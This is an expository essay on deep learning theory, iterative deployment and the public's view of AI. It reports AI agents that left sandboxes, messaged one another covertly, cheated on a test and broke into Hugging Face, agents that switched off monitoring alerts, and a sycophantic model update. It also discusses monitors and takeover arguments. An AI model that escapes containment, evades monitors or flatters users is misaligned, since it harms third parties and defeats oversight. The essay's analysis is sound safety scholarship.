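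Double descent matters less in practice than its fame suggests. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) points out that it generally doesn't appear when developers scale up language models, perhaps because common precautions such as stopping training early remove the peak in error. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) denies that it was ever a mystery specific to deep learning, since linear models show it too. For theorists, it mainly corrected the false belief that making a model too large must make it generalise worse. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns against the opposite belief, that a larger model always generalises better.

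### Carrying a learning rate from a small network to a large one

Theory has helped developers more in choosing the learning rate. With the usual set-up, the best learning rate falls as a network gets wider, that is, as the number of units in each layer grows. A developer who tunes the rate on a narrow network therefore gets the wrong value for a wide one, which is too expensive to tune directly.

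The remedy comes from calculating how a single unit's sum changes as its layer grows. The unit adds up n inputs, each multiplied by a weight. Suppose each input is about 1. Before training, the weights are random, so positive and negative contributions mostly cancel and the sum grows only as fast as √n. Starting weights of about 1/√n therefore keep the sum near 1 at any width.

During training, each weight moves in whichever direction reduces the loss, so the changes add up instead of cancelling as random changes would. Under a rule like AdamW, every weight moves by roughly the learning rate η at each step, so a unit's sum over n inputs changes by about n × η. At a learning rate of 0.001, the sum changes by 0.1 with 100 inputs, which is reasonable, but by 10 with 10,000 inputs, which overwhelms whatever the unit was computing. To keep the change at 0.1 with 100 times as many inputs, the developer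 has to divide the learning rate by 100.

Theorists write this as η = η₀ × (width)^c, where c is −1 in the example, and ask which exponents let training still work as the width goes to infinity. Simon and colleagues explain that every choice under which training neither diverges nor stalls leads to one of two kinds of training. In "lazy" training, the units inside the network barely change, and the output improves only because many tiny changes add up. In "rich" training, the units change and can come to respond to new things. Most tasks need rich training, and one set of exponents, the maximal update parameterisation or μP, produces it. The developer then only has to find η₀, which she can do on a small network.

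*Tensor Programs V* (2022) tested this on language models. With settings tuned on a network of 13 million weights, BERT-large, which has 350 million, beat its published results. The tuning took about as much compute as training BERT-large once. With settings tuned on a network of 40 million weights, a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion also beat its published results, and the tuning took 7% as much compute as the training. The small amount of compute is more impressive than the improvement on GPT-3's results, which may not have been very hard to achieve, since Wen and colleagues later doubled the training speed of a small network by changing only the learning rate in GPT-3's recipe.

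This is a clear success for theory, but it has limits. The argument holds for infinitely wide networks, and Simon and colleagues say that it doesn't fully explain why the method works so well at ordinary widths. The method's success there depends on how quickly the best settings stop changing as a network grows. Studies from 2024 and 2025 suggest that a few summary statistics of the network settle early and largely determine the best settings, which would explain why the method works. Depth is a harder problem than width. Theorists have two ways of scaling a network to infinitely many layers, which lead real language models to different solutions, and nobody yet knows which matters more. Developers also need rules for newer components, such as the "experts" in networks that use only some of their weights for each word.

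### Learning mechanics

Simon and colleagues count these rules among five lines of evidence that a scientific theory of deep learning is on its way. They call the theory learning mechanics because weights move in response to the slopes of the loss, much as objects move in response to forces. It would predict quantities such as the loss without following each weight, just as physicists predict the pressure of a gas without following each molecule.

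Part of the evidence comes from networks simple enough to solve exactly. If every layer only multiplies and adds, with no other operations in between, the network can learn nothing but straight-line relationships, yet its training is surprisingly lifelike. In 2014 Andrew Saxe and colleagues showed that such a network can learn each pattern in its data separately. For two layers, if s is the strength of a pattern and u is how much of it the network has learned, then

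du/dt = 2u(s − u)

Learning is slow at first because u is small, then speeds up, and stops when u reaches s. A pattern twice as strong takes roughly half as long to learn, so the network learns the strongest patterns first. The equation does not apply to ordinary networks, but they also tend to learn simple things before complicated ones.

Other results come from taking a quantity such as width to infinity, then checking whether smaller networks behave similarly. Simon and colleagues repeated an experiment in which a network of 200 units learns to imitate a network of three. When they multiplied the large network's output by 0.1, training was rich and its units lined up with the small network's three units. With a multiplier of 30, the large network's units hardly moved, although the loss still fell.

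Simple laws found by measurement are a third kind of evidence. Scaling laws are the best known, but theorists have made more progress in explaining why the curvature of the loss settles at about 2 divided by the learning rate. According to a 2022 analysis, the weights begin to oscillate when the curvature passes this limit, and because the loss is not exactly quadratic, the oscillations push them towards regions of lower curvature. Later calculations of the weights' path closely match experiments. Theorists do not yet know why the curvature rises to this limit in realistic networks.

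Besides the learning-rate rules, there is evidence that very different networks can end up alike. Image generators with different designs produced nearly identical pictures when researchers started them from the same random noise. If the details of the design don't matter much, a theory may be able to leave them out. How alike the networks are on the inside is less certain, because the answer depends on how researchers measure similarity.

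The paper also answers people who doubt that such a theory is possible or worth having. Some object that theorists have already tried for decades. Simon and colleagues reply that the networks most worth measuring are recent, that many more scientists now work on the problem, and that other sciences also took decades. This is reasonable, but theorists could say much the same after another thirty years without success, as Lenat did about CYC. Others object that language models are too complicated. Simon and colleagues reply that partial theories are already useful, and the learning-rate rules support this. Some critics think that only a model's behaviour matters, or that what researchers lack is a theory of data. Simon and colleagues largely agree that studying behaviour and developing a theory of data are also necessary. They compare learning mechanics to physics, interpretability to biology,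 and the study of a model's personality and goals to psychology.

They also consider whether AI will work out the theory first. They expect breakthroughs to come from people working with AI, which is a guess. Their better argument is that people who want to oversee AI systems need a theory that people can follow. If only another AI system could check an explanation, the overseers would have to trust that system.

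### Networks with no short description

A more basic objection is that there may be no short explanation to find. Alex Smola, one of the researchers Goldblum and colleagues interviewed in 2023, called understanding such flexible functions in general "mission impossible". Max Welling thought that people might have to live with systems that reason in ways too foreign to grasp, and that this could be acceptable if there were a way to certify them. He said he steps into aeroplanes without a clue how their software works. But other people do know how that software works, and certifying it depends partly on them.

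Zachary Lipton doubted that older methods were ever as well understood as they seemed. Theorists could analyse how those methods learned from a set of features, but people had chosen the features by hand, and nobody had a theory of that choice, which practitioners thought mattered more than the method. Deep networks find their own features, so the part that nobody understood now happens inside the network. If Lipton is right, this gap in understanding existed before deep learning, which mainly made it impossible for theorists to ignore.

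The random-label experiment is a case where a short description is impossible. Choosing among ten labels takes about 3.3 bits of information, so 50,000 random labels take about 166,000 bits, or 21 kilobytes. A much shorter description of what the memorising network does with its training photographs would compress a random list, which is almost always impossible. The network that adds numbers on a clock is at the other extreme, since five frequencies and some trigonometry cover nearly everything it does. A language model presumably lies between them, because it has both general methods, such as those Claude uses for addition, and a vast number of separate facts, like Lillicrap and Kording's clowns and balloons.

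Andrew Gordon Wilson is more hopeful. He told Goldblum and colleagues that larger models often compress their data better and find simpler solutions. This is good evidence against the idea that trained networks are just enormous lists. But compression doesn't necessarily make a network easier to understand, just as compressing a computer file doesn't make it easier to read.

The objection rules out only some kinds of theory. Nobody can summarise the random labels, but a statistician can predict, without looking inside the network, that it will get about 10% of new photographs right. A theory can therefore predict a network's overall performance even if the network's contents can't be summarised. Simon and colleagues want learning mechanics to also describe how training proceeds, the final weights and what happens inside the network, though not in every detail. They write that a map as detailed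 as the world would be as large as the world, and of little use. The theory they want would leave out details such as why a chatbot gave one particular answer.

### What theorists still have to measure

Theorists of deep learning depend on experiments at nearly every stage. The first theory of how infinitely wide networks train was elegant and exact, but it described lazy training. The units in real networks do change, and the theory often overestimated how many examples such networks would need. Theorists therefore looked for a different limit and found one in which training is rich. According to theory, η₀ should carry over from one width to another, but the developer still has to train small networks to find its value. Simon and colleagues advise newcomers to run experiments often and to include one in every paper if they can.

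Theorists cannot yet derive many facts about large language models. They can't predict the exponents in a scaling law from the data and the architecture, so developers have to fit them empirically. They don't know why AdamW and Muon train language models better than the simplest learning rule. They have no agreed definition of a "feature", although interpretability researchers constantly rely on the idea. Many suspect that training favours simple solutions, which might explain the random-label result, but nobody has found a measure of simplicity that works in general.

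All of these questions concern training or numbers such as the loss. Studying the meaning of what a model says raises a further difficulty, because mathematics needs exact definitions. Simon and colleagues suggest trying to write a formula that distinguishes dogs from cats using the brightness of each pixel. This is extremely hard, and "a harmful request" is no easier to define than "a dog". Theory can help a developer choose the learning rate for a chatbot, but she could not have used it to predict that the chatbot might refuse a request phrased in the present tense and grant the same request phrased in the past tense.

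## What systems in use reveal

Releasing an AI system can reveal failures that its developers couldn't derive from theory and didn't think to test for. OpenAI has a policy of learning this way, which it calls iterative deployment. It releases a model, watches how people use and misuse it, and applies the lessons to the next model. This extends "Build it and see" beyond the laboratory and involves the public in the experiment.

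### The argument for releasing early

In 2019, OpenAI held back GPT-2, an early language model, for fear of malicious uses. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* attributes this caution to an assumption that AI would become powerful in one sudden jump and that earlier systems were only practice for it. The company now expects a long series of systems, each somewhat more useful than the last. If it is right, developers can learn how to make the next system safe by studying the current one in use, and the public has time to adapt.

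OpenAI reported in 2022, about two years after opening GPT-3 to outside developers, that misuse often differed from what it had feared most. Its staff had prepared for political disinformation, but they also had to deal with spam for dubious medical products.

Use also produces far more evidence than testing. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous advice in one conversation out of 10,000. A tester who holds 3,000 conversations has about a 26% chance of seeing this at least once. If people hold a million conversations with the released chatbot, it will happen about 100 times. Somebody still has to notice the failures, and some kinds are easier to notice than others.

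A developer can start by observing how a system works when its own employees use it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long tasks that a limited group inside the company was using. The model failed in ways that pre-deployment tests had not covered. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, trained the model further and added a monitor that follows the whole task. It then restored limited access.

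OpenAI has a partial explanation for one of these failures. It found that its models got worse at remembering their instructions as a task went on, and that a model trained to remember better also stayed within its limits for longer. If nothing else changed at the same time, this is evidence that forgetting instructions helped cause the failure, which a patch alone would not provide.

### When there is no second try

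In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022), the AI researcher John Wentworth agrees that people are good at trying a design, seeing what goes wrong and fixing it. He argues that if developers can keep seeing and fixing the problems with advanced AI, humanity will probably survive. A catastrophe would therefore most likely come from a problem that this process can't handle, so he concludes that people who want to prevent one should work on such problems.

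Iteration can fail when a problem stays hidden. Developers train chatbots partly by rewarding answers that people approve of, and a model can earn approval with answers that only seem good. Each round of corrections removes the faults people noticed, so the faults that remain tend to be hard to notice.

Learning from systems in use can also fail because nobody gets to try again. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that developers can learn only from systems too weak to overpower people, but that their methods have to work on the first system strong enough to do so. If the methods fail then, they argue, nobody will be left to apply the lesson. They compare the problem to launching a space probe, which engineers can't reach once it has left.

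Critics reply that people who must succeed at the first attempt can still practise beforehand. In May 1969 the crew of Apollo 10 flew a lander to within about 15 kilometres of the Moon's surface, and two months later Apollo 11 landed at the first attempt. This is a fair point, but the engineers could trust the rehearsal because they understood gravity and rocket engines well enough to calculate the last 15 kilometres. AI developers have no comparable theory of what changes between a model that can't escape their control and one that can. *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?*, a reply to Wentworth, asks whether careful iteration could turn a fairly powerful AI that accepts correction in familiar situations into one that always accepts it. Its author still thinks trying this with a superintelligence would be reckless and would probably fail.

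Anthropic made a more practical case for experiments in *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023). It argued that some dangers appear only in capable models, so researchers need such models to study them. It also admitted that it did not know how hard alignment would be. If experiments showed that alignment was extremely hard, researchers would at least have evidence they could use to persuade other developers to stop. Researchers can also deliberately look for hidden problems, as Betley and colleagues did when they trained a model to misbehave only after a certain phrase.

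The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that a first failure would be so catastrophic. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they expect organisations to give AI systems important responsibilities slowly, after the systems have proved reliable at lesser ones. A system that took instructions absurdly literally would fail at some minor job long before anyone let it run a factory. Their argument assumes that people decide what a system can access.

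### An update that users liked

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model most people were using in ChatGPT. The company had made five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness in the previous year and expected this one to be fairly subtle. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), developers had tested several changes separately, including new ways of using feedback and memory, and each had looked beneficial. The combined model did well on the company's benchmarks, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it.

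Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, though their concern was more about its tone than flattery. The company's written principles discouraged sycophancy, and some of its researchers were studying related problems, but nobody tested for it before releases. OpenAI released the model because its metrics were good, despite a few people's unease.

The update reached all users on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, OpenAI could see from early usage and user feedback that something was wrong. The model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. That night the company changed the instructions that the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

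*Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a page on OpenAI's forum, quotes the company's first explanation of the failure, which was that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. A few days later, OpenAI explained that a model receives rewards from several sources during training, and that the update had added one based on users clicking thumbs up or thumbs down. It believed that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

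An example with invented numbers shows how changes that are harmless separately can do this together. Suppose the main signal gives a frank answer 0.9 and a flattering one 0.6, while each new signal gives the frank answer 0.5 and the flattering one 0.9. The model learns to give whichever answer has the higher weighted average:

| Signals in use | Frank answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| Main signal only | 0.90 | 0.60 |
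| One new signal with a weight of 25% | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| Two new signals with 25% each | 0.70 | 0.75 |

A developer who tests either new signal alone will find that the model still favors frank answers over flattering ones. OpenAI didn't need an explanation to restore the old version, and it called the one it gave an early assessment. Confirming that explanation would require training models with different combinations of the changes and measuring how flattering each model's answers are.

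After the failure, the company added tests for sycophancy to its release process and promised to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when the metrics look good. A defender of iterative deployment could reasonably point out that users exposed a fault within days that the tests had missed, and that the developer could undo it.

In other respects, the case weakens the argument for the policy. Users' approval was part of the cause of the sycophancy, so a trial that measured approval was almost certain to miss it. People at OpenAI had already thought of sycophancy and could have tested for it. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and restoring the old model could not undo the effects of any advice they had already followed.

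### What developers thought AI did for them

People can misjudge a system even when they have nothing to gain from being wrong. In 2025 METR asked 16 experienced programmers to work on 246 real tasks from open-source projects they knew well. For each task, METR decided at random whether they could use AI tools. The programmers predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they estimated that it had saved them 20%. In fact, they took 19% longer when they could use AI, though with so few people the true slowdown could have been anywhere from about 2% to 39%.

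For a job that would take 100 minutes without AI, the programmers expected to need 76 minutes with it. Afterwards they believed they had needed 80, but they had actually needed 119. Each programmer did each task only once, so they never saw how long it would have taken the other way. Randomly assigning tasks to be done with or without AI made it possible to compare the two.

The result applied to particular people using the tools of early 2025. METR began a larger trial that August and reported on it in February 2026. Programmers returning from the first trial seemed to finish about 18% faster with AI, and new recruits about 4% faster, but the margins of error in both groups included no effect. METR did not trust these figures because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI, and some refused to take part or held back tasks they did not want to risk doing without it.

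A trial of AI tools can miss a real benefit if programmers hold back the tasks that AI speeds up. Suppose AI halves the time a programmer needs for five of her ten tasks and makes no difference to the other five. If she submits only the other five, the trial will show no benefit. METR thought it likely that AI was speeding programmers up more in early 2026 than a year before, but it could not say by how much, because the tools had become so popular that it was hard to find anyone to compare their users with.

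### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. The model mainly responsible, which OpenAI had not released, was taking a test, and nobody had asked it to attack Hugging Face.

The test, ExploitGym, measures how well AI agents can exploit flaws in software. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company ran the test with weaker safeguards than its products have, to find out what the models could do. It thought this was safe because the agents worked in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers with no general access to the internet or to one another. OpenAI had tested the sandbox and had built monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but it was not running the monitors on these tests.

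Signs of trouble had been appearing for two months. In May, during training, agents began leaving messages for one another and found a way onto the internet. An OpenAI team noticed some of this in late May. On 4 July the agents' activity caused an outage, and the security team closed the gaps it knew about and rebuilt the affected service. The rebuild happened to erase the messages, but the people leading the response did not yet understand why the messages mattered. The service was running again by 8 July, and that day the agents were back on the internet and exchanging messages.

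Agents that were stuck on their test problems then looked for the answers elsewhere. Over the next few days they broke into Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, before OpenAI knew it was responsible. An alert at OpenAI on 19 July led to an investigation. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), the company discovered its role when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them.

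Two employees had warned OpenAI executives months before the failure that the company was not properly monitoring new models during tests, according to emails described in DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security*, a New York Times report. The executives replied that the tests had to move quickly so that the models could come out on time. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several signs and failed to act on others.

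OpenAI believes the agents rarely gave up and took bigger risks as they ran out of legitimate ideas. The agents' messages during the attack fit this view. Before the incident, none of OpenAI's models had solved 198 of the test's 898 problems, and some of these may have no known solution. Those 198 made up 93% of the problems the agents discussed in their messages, so an unsolved problem was about 47 times as likely to come up as one of the other 700.

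Many agents had already obtained the answer by cheating. They kept going because they had read a public description of the test and believed it would also check how they had found the answer. OpenAI's version did not check this, so the attack on Hugging Face did not improve their scores.

OpenAI then searched the records of earlier training. In one run that had contributed to the model, agents had increasingly probed off-limits parts of their environment, and training had sometimes rewarded them for it. Unauthorised messages between agents had also become more common. The company suspects that the messaging came from legitimate training in which agents work as a team. These hypotheses are sensible, but they are based on one model's history. Testing them would require training a similar model without the suspected cause.

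OpenAI tested one contributing factor experimentally. It built a new evaluation of how often a model tries to compromise infrastructure while working on ExploitGym, and found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions. OpenAI also found that its current monitor would have raised an alarm more than a day before the break-in. That result should be treated with more caution, because the company had used what it learned from the incident to improve its monitoring.

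Outsiders have checked only part of OpenAI's account. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, published their own analysis, but according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked them to study only 7 to 13 July. That period excludes the signs in May and the training that may have produced the behaviour.

The incident is a problem for Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation that people will discover a system is unreliable while it still has little responsibility, because nobody had decided to give these agents access to Hugging Face. It also makes testing harder to distinguish from deployment, since a test that affects other people's computers is a kind of use. But the damage was limited, people found out within days, and OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and changed its practices. Supporters of learning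 from small failures would hope for this kind of outcome.

### More incidents after the repairs

OpenAI strengthened the containment of its research systems, extended its monitoring and paused some training. It also began rewarding models for recognising a broken task and stopping. These measures did not prevent further incidents. In September, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reported that the company had disclosed six more cases and was introducing a new internal reporting process. On 20 September a research model in training again got limited access to the internet. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* that OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days.

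In October OpenAI disclosed that agents working on two internal coding tasks had weakened and switched off alerts from a system that monitors models for misbehavior. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Flags AI Misalignment As Agents Turned Off Safety Alerts* (2026) reports that the company did not "yet have a satisfying explanation" but responded with more reviews and stricter requirements.

A patch made without an explanation of the failure may block only the route that agents took last time. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) recommended training the most advanced models with no live access to the internet and advised against relying on sandboxes alone. The company now has teams of its strongest models try to break out so that it can find the gaps first, which is still trial and error but in a safer setting.

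### Arguing for safety in advance

Builders of aircraft and nuclear power stations can't learn mainly from accidents, so they have to argue beforehand that accidents are unlikely. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that AI developers should likewise be able to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. A safety case requires the developer to explain why a system shouldn't have a serious fault, whereas ordinary testing only requires that nobody finds one.

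OpenAI called for something similar on 28 September 2026, eight days after the training model reached the internet. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any advanced reinforcement learning, the stage in which models learn from rewards. It calls full safety cases an aspiration and concedes that they are hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation, because more capable models develop new and complex behaviour.

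The guidelines cover how developers train, contain and monitor models. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* says that developers should check training tasks for opportunities to cheat, keep records that agents can't alter, and track whether models recognise that they are being tested. The programs that assign rewards should not have access to a model's written reasoning, because training could then teach the model to keep its intentions out of that reasoning, the kind of hidden problem that worries Wentworth. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* adds that several senior managers should review each case and any of them should be able to veto the training.

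The guidelines do not cover deployment, even inside the company. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought they would be a great improvement if OpenAI fully carried them out, but he wasn't sure they would be enough. By November the company said it had introduced safety cases and was requiring stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training.

Testing each safeguard separately does not show how often they will fail together. OpenAI relies on several layers of protection so that one can catch what another misses. Suppose the sandbox fails once in 100 dangerous attempts and the monitor misses one in 100. If the failures are independent, both layers will fail once in 10,000 attempts. But a model capable of leaving the sandbox may also be good at evading the monitor. If the monitor misses half of the attempts that get past the sandbox, both layers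 will fail once in 200 attempts. The agents that switched off the alerts in October are a reason to doubt that the failures are independent.

Someone who understood why the two layers fail could tell whether one cause might defeat both. Without that knowledge, the developer has to test the layers together against models as capable as the one she is worried about, and she may not have such a model until training is well under way.

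OpenAI has since proposed thresholds that no developer should cross without showing that it has adequate safeguards. News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the first threshold would depend on whether people can still reliably monitor the models. To decide when a model has reached it, the company suggests using perplexity, along with other evaluations. Perplexity is the loss in another form:

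perplexity = e^L

A loss of 2.6 gives a perplexity of about 13.5, which means the model is on average as uncertain about the next word fragment as if it were choosing among 13 or 14 equally likely options. A loss of 2.5 gives a perplexity of about 12.2.

Developers can predict a network's loss before they train it, but the loss doesn't show whether a monitor will catch a model misbehaving. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and doesn't capture improvements from step-by-step reasoning.

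### Incidents without a total

In 1961 the Australian obstetrician William McBride wrote a letter to *The Lancet* about thalidomide, a drug for morning sickness. He reported severe abnormalities in almost 20% of the babies whose mothers had taken it, and noted that about 1.5% of all babies are born with abnormalities. His letter was persuasive because it contained both numbers. If he had only described several affected babies, readers could not have told whether the drug had caused the abnormalities.

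Reports of AI failures usually omit how many times nothing went wrong, so they can show that a failure is possible but not how often it happens. A case in July 2026, for example, showed that AI agents could break into another company unprompted. The New York Times counted about a dozen incidents in which OpenAI's systems hacked organisations, hid mistakes or otherwise misbehaved, more than at any other company. OpenAI's models may be worse, or the company may run more agents, watch them more closely or disclose more of what it finds. Google, Meta and Anthropic have also reported escapes from test environments.

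Better monitoring can make a safer system look more dangerous. Suppose a developer runs a million tasks, 100 of them go badly wrong, and it notices 10% of those failures. It will report 10 incidents. The next year, only 50 in a million tasks go badly wrong, but the developer has learned to notice 60% of the failures, so it reports 30 incidents. OpenAI's disclosures in the autumn of 2026 came as it was extending its monitoring and changing how employees report problems, so the number of disclosures is a poor guide to whether its models were getting worse.

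The re-test on ExploitGym is more informative, because the company could count both the runs in which the model misbehaved and those in which it didn't. But the risk that remains after a hundredfold reduction depends on the original rate. If that rate was one run in ten, the new rate is one in 1,000, and a company that runs 100,000 such tasks should expect about 100 attempts to compromise its infrastructure. If it was one in 10,000, the company should expect about one attempt per million tasks. Both estimates apply only to tasks like those in ExploitGym.

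## What the public is told and what it infers

Most people will never read an incident report or a safety case. They learn what AI can do from announcements and news stories, and then from trying it themselves. Developers often don't know a system's limits, so they can't tell the public, and people guess instead.

### One benchmark, two scores

OpenAI's announcement of 3 September 2026, *GPT-6 Astra*, states that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score". A model saturates a benchmark when it scores so high that a better model could hardly beat it. A table in the announcement put the 99.9% beside 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous model. A reader could easily conclude that OpenAI had gone from near-total failure to perfection in one generation.

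ARC-AGI-3 consists of turn-based games without instructions. The player must work out the rules and the aim by trying things, and the score depends partly on how few actions this takes. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, adjusted the difficulty by testing the games on people, who can solve all of them. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize gives Astra's results with two harnesses. A harness is the software around a model, and it determines, among other things, what the model can remember between requests.

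In the standard harness, every model gets the same simple interface and keeps only the notes it chooses to write down. The "Provider Adapter" harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. ARC Prize ran Astra in both, at six settings for how much the model reasons before acting:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
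|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra scored 34 points higher with OpenAI's features and no reasoning effort than it did in the standard harness at maximum effort, so the harness made more difference than the reasoning setting.

Sol's 7.8% came from the standard harness, so the fair comparison is 62.7% with 7.8%, as TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out. That is still an eightfold improvement. The technology site admits that its own launch coverage compared 99.9% with 7.8% without mentioning the harness, so even specialist journalists missed the difference at first.

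OpenAI did disclose it, in a footnote stating that Astra's run "changes two settings to better match real-world performance". The company already knew how much such settings could matter, because its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), published in July, describes the same change for Sol. If the settings would also have tripled the 7.8%, the 99.9% should have been compared with about 23%.

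Both of Astra's scores are valid. The 99.9% shows what the whole system can do, using features that any customer who builds software on Astra can also switch on, according to TNW. The 62.7% is more useful for comparing models from different companies. OpenAI made the table misleading by putting results from different conditions in one row.

The word "saturates" may lead people to infer that Astra has artificial general intelligence, because the benchmark's name contains "AGI". ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. It does not claim that Astra has AGI, and it wrote when it launched the benchmark that saturating it would not prove that a model did. The benchmark's games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life. People who hear of a perfect score will probably assume that the benchmark has construct validity, meaning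 that it measures general intelligence, but ARC Prize doesn't claim that a perfect score shows this much.

### Scores that changed after publication

In *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, Forlini (2026) compared archived copies of OpenAI's announcement. The first copy, from 2:23 p.m., listed Astra's rate of hallucination (making things up) as 4.2%. The listed rate was 2% by 5:20 p.m. and 4.2% again by the following evening. OpenAI first reported that Fable 5.1, a model from its rival Anthropic, scored 87.8% on a set of very hard mathematics problems. It changed that score to 78%, then to 83%, and a later copy has 87.8% again. Some of the changes favoured Anthropic, including higher scores for two of its models on a health benchmark.

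OpenAI told Forlini that the edits were fixes and that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points depending on the exact version of the model, the harness and the run. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at the company Snorkel AI, was not surprised, since all of these are usually still changing in the last days before a launch. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy of Stanford suspected "benchmaxxing", or rerunning evaluations under different conditions to get the highest score.

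Journalists who received the announcement in advance saw an ARC-AGI-3 score of 98.6%, which ARC Prize measured at maximum effort. The published score of 99.9% matches the result at high effort. OpenAI states that each score is the highest at any effort level, so replacing the figure followed its rule. But if scores vary by chance, the highest of six scores will tend to be a little too high.

Reuel and Hardy also looked up the hallucination test in Astra's system card, the technical document that a developer publishes with a model. They found "barely any details about the evaluation", not even the number of test items. Without that number, nobody outside the company can tell whether the change from 4.2% to 2% could be due to chance. With 100 items, the margin of error around 4.2% would be about four points either way, so chance could explain the change. With 5,000 items, the margin would be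 about half a point, and chance would be a very unlikely explanation.

Readers also need to know how many cases are behind a score of zero. OpenAI reported that Astra went beyond its authorised target in 0% of cases in a test modelled on the Hugging Face incident, compared with 48% for Sol without its usual safeguards. That is a large improvement however many cases there were. But 100 runs with no violations would still be compatible with a true rate of nearly 3%, and readers who see "0%" are likely to assume that Astra never goes beyond its target.

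Developers had made claims before that their tests didn't support. In November 2022 Meta released Galactica, a language model for scientists meant to summarise research and write encyclopedia articles. Users soon got it to write fluent nonsense, including a history of bears in space, and Meta withdrew the public version after three days. In February 2023 Google advertised its chatbot Bard with an answer that credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the first picture of a planet outside the solar system, though astronomers had taken one in 2004. Google's parent company lost about $100 billion in market value in a day.

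An astronomer could spot Bard's mistake in seconds. A reader had to follow a footnote and then find another organisation's table to notice that 99.9% and 7.8% came from different harnesses. The claims of 2026 were arguably more accurate than those of 2022 but harder for outsiders to check.

### A product that talks

Even if its developer announced nothing, a chatbot would give the impression that it means what it says, because it answers in sentences and people are used to sentences coming from someone who means them. In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) agree with Rahimi that machine learning is alchemy. Their own reason is that developers present AI as something that can tell us things and make suggestions, but "have no theory that justifies that contentful presentation of their product".

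The two philosophers invent a customer, Lucie, whose bank refuses her a mortgage because a trained network called SmartCredit has given her a score of 550. Lucie asks what makes the number an assessment of her creditworthiness rather than just a number. An invented engineer, Alfred, who thinks philosophers should go away, replies that saying a program tells anyone anything is only loose talk. He says SmartCredit does some arithmetic and produces a number, which the bank uses because the program is reliable.

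The philosopher in the dialogue brings up SkinVision, a program that examines photographs of moles. It prints "Malignancy chance = 73%", and a doctor then tells the patient that the mole is probably malignant. If the print-out means nothing, it is a surprising coincidence that it matches what the doctor means. Alfred answers that the programmer wrote the labels, so the programmer is the one speaking. But if the programmer had made the same calculation print "Subject is guilty of second degree murder", nobody would think that SkinVision had become legal software. Alfred admits this and says that its training made it a medical detector whatever the label, which concedes that the meaning doesn't come only from the programmer's words.

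Cappelen and Dever don't claim to have refuted Alfred, and he has a good answer for SkinVision. Someone can collect 1,000 moles that the program rated 73% likely to be malignant and count how many turn out to be. If about 730 do, the label is justified, with or without a theory of meaning. Chatbots are a harder case because they produce sentences on every subject, mostly without a number attached, and no single count could justify presenting all of those sentences as information.

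The philosophers have since proposed a bolder view. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) quotes a book in which they call ChatGPT "a full-blown linguistic and cognitive agent", with beliefs and desires. Other philosophers dispute this. Even if it is true, the companies were already selling chatbots that talk before anyone had argued for it.

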